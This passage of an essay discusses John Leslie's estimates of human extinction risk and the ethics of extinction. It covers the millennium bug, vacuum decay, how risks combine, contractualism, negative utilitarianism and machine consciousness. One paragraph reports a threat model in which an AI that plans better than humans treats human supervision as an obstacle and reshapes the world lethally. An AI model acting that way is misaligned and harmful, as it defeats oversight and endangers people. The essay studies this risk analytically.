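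Leslie had several worries about computers. They controlled nuclear weapons to an extent that governments kept secret, and they ran information systems whose failure might be catastrophic. People working on artificial intelligence also often expected machines to overtake humans during the coming century. Some of them thought it might then be good for computers to replace us completely, because computers could be cleverer, happier and longer-lived. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that computers might soon be working towards it too. He objected that it was far from clear that a computer, however intelligent, could ever be conscious. Leslie's 1999 report *Risking human extinction* still listed the deliberate replacement of humans as a threat.

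The millennium bug soon tested the worry about failing systems. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year and were likely to misread 2000. In his critical notice of the book, Smith records that Leslie answered one criticism by citing press forecasts from 1996. The most extreme was that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash and paralyse whole societies, and the US Defense Department had warned that some weapon systems might run out of control. As 2000 approached, The Nation's *The 'Nightmare Scenario'* also took the bug seriously and expressed most concern about nuclear arsenals and power plants.

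The date passed without a serious breakdown. Governments and companies had spent heavily on repairs, so this does not prove the fears were baseless. But even the forecasts Leslie chose were of paralysed societies, which is far short of extinction. An accidental nuclear war would probably also fall short of it. One group of researchers has estimated that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mainly through crop failure and famine. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

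Artificial intelligence has become much more prominent in later assessments. Of the AI dangers that ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses, the one most directly linked to extinction is losing control of a system that plans better than humans. Such a system might treat human supervision as an obstacle and change the environment in ways that killed us, because our survival did not matter to its goals. This could happen even if nobody wanted humans replaced, unlike in Leslie's main example.

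Ord puts the risk from advanced AI at about one in ten over the next century, three times his figure for engineered pandemics, whereas Leslie's writings place more emphasis on pandemics. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Many other leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

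### A disaster in empty space

Moving to other stars would not protect humans from one of the stranger dangers Leslie describes. He wrote in 2002 that most physicists believe invisible fields fill all of space and determine the properties of atoms. Such a field might be only "metastable", like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. A violent enough experiment could dislodge the field, making it drop to a lower energy inside a tiny bubble. The bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light, destroying the Earth and eventually the galaxy.

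Leslie admitted that the danger might be illusory and was certainly not immediate. Cosmic rays collide at energies perhaps several million times higher than any accelerator could then produce, and have done no harm. He worried about experiments that might one day exceed those energies, and wanted enforceable limits on them. The 2025 review gives a similar assessment. The physicist Martin Rees, whom Leslie cites, holds that experiments within our current powers pose no risk under the most favoured theories, although some alternative theories allow one.

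### Adding up the risks

Leslie's reason for not combining these dangers into a total, as Bracewell quotes it, was that the total risk "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". That is a good reason not to add the risks together, since twenty dangers of 6 per cent each would come to 120 per cent. But it doesn't count against the actuaries' method of multiplying the chances of survival. Five independent risks of 1 per cent, for example, give:

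P(extinction) = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

The total is 4.9 per cent, almost the same as the 5 per cent Leslie guessed in 1996.

If the dangers are not independent, the total can change. Five risks of 1 per cent can total anywhere from 1 per cent, if all five would strike in exactly the same circumstances, to 5 per cent, if no two can happen together.

The more serious problem is that one disaster can change the probability of another, so estimating each in isolation gives the wrong answer. Suppose germ warfare has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction in a stable world and a 4 per cent chance after an environmental collapse. If the chance of such a collapse is 20 per cent, the overall risk from germ warfare is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 per cent, even if the collapse itself could never kill everyone. Leslie's remark about pollution and war describes this kind of connection, which a calculation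 that treated the two as independent would miss.

Bracewell also wanted Leslie to work out the average time until extinction. If the yearly risk were constant, a 5 per cent chance of extinction over five centuries would imply an average of about 9,700 years, and the book's 30 per cent would imply about 1,400. These averages are rather misleading, because Leslie did not think the risk was constant. He expected humans to be much safer once they had spread beyond the Earth.

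Later researchers have not solved the problem of how to estimate extinction risk. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, concluded that none of the existing estimates rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Many of the available estimates, like Leslie's, are personal judgements.

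Some of those judgements are much gloomier than Leslie's. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, although he includes permanent collapses that leave some people alive. Specialists surveyed in 2008 gave a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Neither estimate relies on birth rank. Leslie's comparable figure was 5 per cent over five centuries, so a reader who trusts the later estimates could reach his pessimistic conclusion about the galaxy without the doomsday argument.

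Leslie also suggested a way to judge the total danger without assessing each threat. Our galaxy has billions of stars like the Sun, yet we detect no sign of other civilizations. Perhaps many arose before ours and destroyed themselves soon after developing advanced technology. Leslie acknowledged that this reasoning assumes intelligent life evolves easily. If it hardly ever evolves, we should expect to detect no other civilizations even if advanced technology were safe.

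## Whether human extinction would be a tragedy

Leslie's paper is about probability, but it ends with ethics because someone who thinks human extinction would be no loss could accept all its estimates and still see no reason to act on them. Leslie wants his readers to respond to poor odds by trying to improve them, which they will do only if they think survival is worth the effort.

Leslie also counted indifference to extinction among the dangers. In his 1996 essay, he called the doctrines behind it "yet another threat to our survival", though he joked that this assumed anyone listened to philosophers. He listed them again in 1999, alongside nuclear war and new diseases. In a passage of *The End of the World* quoted by Knutsson (2016), he complained that a great many of his colleagues saw "no moral call" to prevent extinction. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright replied in 1997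 that he could not share Leslie's view that this attitude was scandalous.

The value of working to prevent extinction depends on how much the work changes the odds of survival, so low odds alone are not a reason to work harder. Suppose that precautions raise the prior probability of galactic colonization from 80 to 90 per cent. If the doomsday argument applies at full strength, the posterior rises only from 0.004 to 0.009 per cent, a gain of one chance in 20,000. If the argument multiplies the odds of extinction by only about eight, the factor that turns a 5 per cent risk into the 30 per cent of Leslie's 1996 book, the posterior rises from 33 to 53 per cent. Leslie's call for effort is therefore much easier to defend on his moderate version of the argument than on the full-strength version, where it depends on the galactic future being enormously valuable.

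### People who might never exist

In 1996, Leslie complained that many philosophers treated ethics as only a way to settle disputes among people who happen to exist. On their view, merely possible people, such as those who would never be born if the ozone layer were lost, could not have a right to be born. Glannon (2021) defends a similar position in *A world without us*. Glannon argues that future people who will actually exist have the same interest in avoiding suffering as we do, but merely possible people have no rights or interests, so a world without humans "will be good or bad for no one".

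This view is attractive mainly because it explains a common belief about having children. Most people think it wrong to create a child who will live in agony, but few think it wrong not to create a happy one. The suffering child would have a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never conceived does not exist to have one. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström applied the same idea to the whole species in 1978. Knutsson quotes his view that it makes no great difference whether 10 or 100 completely happy generations follow ours, but a substantial difference whether 10 or 100 unhappy ones do.

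Leslie had opposed such views since at least *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* (1983), where he argues that Earth would be "sadly underpopulated" if all life on it had died, rejecting the view that nothing can be sad if nobody is there to be sad about it. In a note, he accuses the philosophers Jan Narveson and Trudy Govier of "moral indifference" towards happy people who are merely possible.

Leslie's wider philosophy suggests a reply that doesn't depend on anyone having a right to be born. In *Value and Existence*, he held that the cosmos might exist because it is ethically required. Nobody existed before the cosmos to have a claim to it, so this requirement cannot be anybody's right or interest. It must simply be a fact that a good world ought to exist. If that makes sense, an empty Earth could be bad because it lacked something good, even with nobody there to miss it. You can accept this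 without believing that an ethical requirement created anything.

The case of the suffering child supports Leslie. Preventing a life of agony benefits nobody who exists, yet it seems clearly better that the life never begins. If the absence of misery can be good without benefiting anyone, the absence of happiness might also be bad without harming anyone. Those who side with Bergström can still reply that only people born into misery would have a complaint. But even if extinction would be bad for no one, as Glannon concludes, it might still be bad.

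### How much would be lost?

Many philosophers who want to prevent extinction think it would be bad mainly because future happy lives would be lost. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, call this the most common argument for making survival a global priority. Leslie's 1983 notes show that he too thought additional happy people made the world better. In them, he observes that a contract theorist like John Rawls could have no grounds for doubling the population if the distribution of happiness stayed the same. Average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average happiness, has the same implication, and Leslie considers this a fatal defect.

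If 8 billion people each have a welfare of 50, doubling their number leaves the average at 50 but raises the total from 400 billion to 800 billion. Extinction would also be no loss by the standard of average welfare if future people would have been exactly as happy as past ones.

However, judging worlds by their total welfare leads to what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. A trillion people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion, so they would make a better world than the 16 billion people at 50. Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, was sympathetic to the main argument of Leslie's book but criticized him for neglecting this problem. Leslie's remark about doubling does not commit him to the repugnant conclusion, since he could say that each additional life adds less value as the population grows. But then the vast population of a galactic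 future would add much less to the tragedy of losing that future.

### What contractualism can object to

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives the sceptical position a more systematic basis in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, and only on their own behalf. She examines four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent people from being born, it would end rational life and civilization, it would cause existing people pain or early death, and it would cause them psychological harm. She accepts only the last two, because only those can be raised by particular people on their own behalf.

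For a contractualist, germ warfare that killed everybody would therefore be a terrible wrong, but extinction might wrong no one if everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered as a result. A contractualist would also set different priorities from Leslie. Parfit observed in 1984 that a war that kills everyone seems far worse than one that kills 99 per cent, because it also destroys the whole human future. The difference is much smaller under a theory that counts only the victims' objections.

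Finneron-Burns's argument works only if merely possible people have no claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek dispute this, drawing on Parfit's suggestion that coming into existence can be good for you even if it is not better for you than never existing. Leslie could respond more simply that contractualism is a theory of what we owe to each other, so extinction could wrong nobody and still be a great loss. This response defends his claim that extinction would be a tragedy, but not the further claim that we have a duty to prevent it.

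### Does it matter when humans die out?

Humans will die out eventually, so precautions can only delay the end. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter exactly when this happens. He still thinks people can reasonably care about the timing for personal reasons, because they want successors who will remember them and value their work, much as many people want children. This desire can be an important part of a good life, but it should give way if the successors would suffer badly.

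Every generation has this reason, including the last. People left without successors a million years from now would lose as much as we would, so delaying extinction seems only to pass the loss on to them. In the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Toby Handfield also argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening extinction, which could leave our descendants with a tragic conflict of duties.

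Leslie can reply that delaying extinction adds all the good lives lived in the meantime. This reply works only if more good lives make a better world, which Leslie asserts against average utilitarianism and Bergström denies.

Johann Frick defends humanity's survival without that premise in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). As James Fanciullo explains, Frick thinks humanity has "final" value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, like great works of art or wonders of nature. Responding properly to this value includes being disposed to ensure that humanity survives. A museum that values a painting tries to make it last, even though every painting will perish one day, but the museum need not want more paintings. Similarly, someone who shares Frick's view can want humanity to continue without wanting a larger population.

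This view answers Lenman better than Leslie does, because it doesn't depend on adding up happy lives. It also changes the reason for colonizing the galaxy from creating quadrillions of people to protecting humanity against disasters on Earth. The view is less helpful for deciding how long humanity needs to last. Valuing humanity gives us a reason to preserve it, but not a way to judge how much worse a history of one million years would be than one of two million.

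### Misery

Leslie's 1983 paper also opposes people who think the absence of life would be preferable because "living can be nasty". Among other sources, he cites Karl Popper, who urges us in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* to minimize avoidable suffering rather than maximize happiness. Negative utilitarianism develops this into a complete moral theory, and its strictest form gives happiness no weight.

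The usual objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would oblige anyone who could destroy the world to do so. Knutsson (2017) notes that critics who make this objection often accept another form of consequentialism, usually traditional utilitarianism. Their own theory has a similar problem, because it would require killing everyone if sufficiently happier beings would replace us. Knutsson (2016) also insists that people who see no need to prolong humanity should be peaceful, and most of them do not propose killing anyone. David Benatar, for example, thinks it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out that way.

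Some of these philosophers think happiness can never compensate for the worst suffering. Ingemar Hedenius, a Swedish philosopher, gave the example of a child slowly tormented to death, and could not see how any beauty or happiness elsewhere could "counterbalance" it. Leslie's principle that good things ought to exist does not resolve this objection, because Hedenius could accept it and still think that a world containing such a child should not exist.

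Schopenhauer's pessimism is easier to challenge because it is partly a claim about what life is like. In *Human Extinction in the Pessimist Tradition*, Moya writes that philosophical pessimists believe life is always filled with suffering. Parfit replied that they wrongly assumed human life could not change. He pointed out that anaesthetics had already removed some of the worst pain, and said that people would soon be able to prevent most human suffering.

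Knutsson answers that a longer history also gives humans more time to create something much worse than an empty world, such as a lasting tyranny. This worry is more serious given the size of Leslie's galactic future. If only one in a thousand of its 6 quadrillion people had a dreadful life, there would be 6 trillion such lives, a hundred times the number of people born so far. Leslie knew how strong the argument from misery could look, and he notes in the book that philosophers discussing a benevolent creator often say our world "might be considered an ethical disaster". That is a problem for his own theory too, since a world that exists because it is ethically required ought to be good.

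### Extinction for the sake of other species

Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, argues that we should prefer human extinction to come sooner rather than later because of the damage humans do to other living things. In his story, an explorer, Bea, is stranded on a planet inhabited by gentle, intelligent creatures, the Rock Lobsters. She discovers that her brain waves are destroying nearly all the planet's life. If she lives, thousands of species will die out within a decade, and no technology can prevent it, so she stops eating and dies.

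Stoner thinks Bea chooses rightly, and that her choice shows preferring extinction is neither incoherent nor necessarily misanthropic. He argues that our position on Earth is relevantly like hers. Humans seem to have wiped out large animals wherever they arrived, long before modern industry. If we could live less destructively but refuse to, he says, we are like a Bea who could change her thought patterns but prefers not to. Such a Bea would have to change or die, and could not go on destroying the planet while hoping to improve one day.

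Humans could go extinct without anyone killing themselves, if people stopped having children. Stoner therefore changes the story so that Bea has frozen embryos she could implant, and her own brain waves are harmless but those of a fetus would be destructive. He thinks her duty is now even stronger, because she gives up only pregnancy and parenthood. Leslie would disagree, because Stoner counts what Bea loses but not the lives her children and their descendants would have had.

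Counting possible people does not settle the dispute in Leslie's favour, though, because future elephants and whales are merely possible too. Leslie would have to show that the human lives gained are worth more than the animal lives and species lost. His 1983 question does not help him, since it concerns the death of all life on Earth, and Stoner wants non-human life to flourish. Frick's view does not show this either, because other species may also be valuable for their own sake. A better reply for Leslie is that if humans spread through the galaxy, most of their future would take place away from Earth, perhaps on lifeless planets with no Rock Lobsters to harm.

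### Would computers have lives worth living?

Leslie suspected that the hope that computers would replace us was also based on "bad philosophy". He doubted that computers would ever be conscious "and therefore have lives worth living". If they were not conscious, they could fill the galaxy with activity and it would still contain nothing he valued.

The step from consciousness to a life worth living is questionable. Qureshi and Wiblin summarize an interview in which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen says that any being with real desires can arguably benefit or be harmed, and that desire may not require subjective experience. He also thinks consciousness may not be enough for a being to matter morally, since a sea creature that experienced only a faint brightness might have no claim on us.

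Leslie's doubt is still a good reason not to risk humanity's whole future on machines that may feel nothing. But if the machines were conscious and much happier than we are, his emphasis on good lives would count in favour of replacing us, at least if nobody suffered in the process. Frick's argument would still give us a reason to refuse, because creating happier successors would not preserve humanity.
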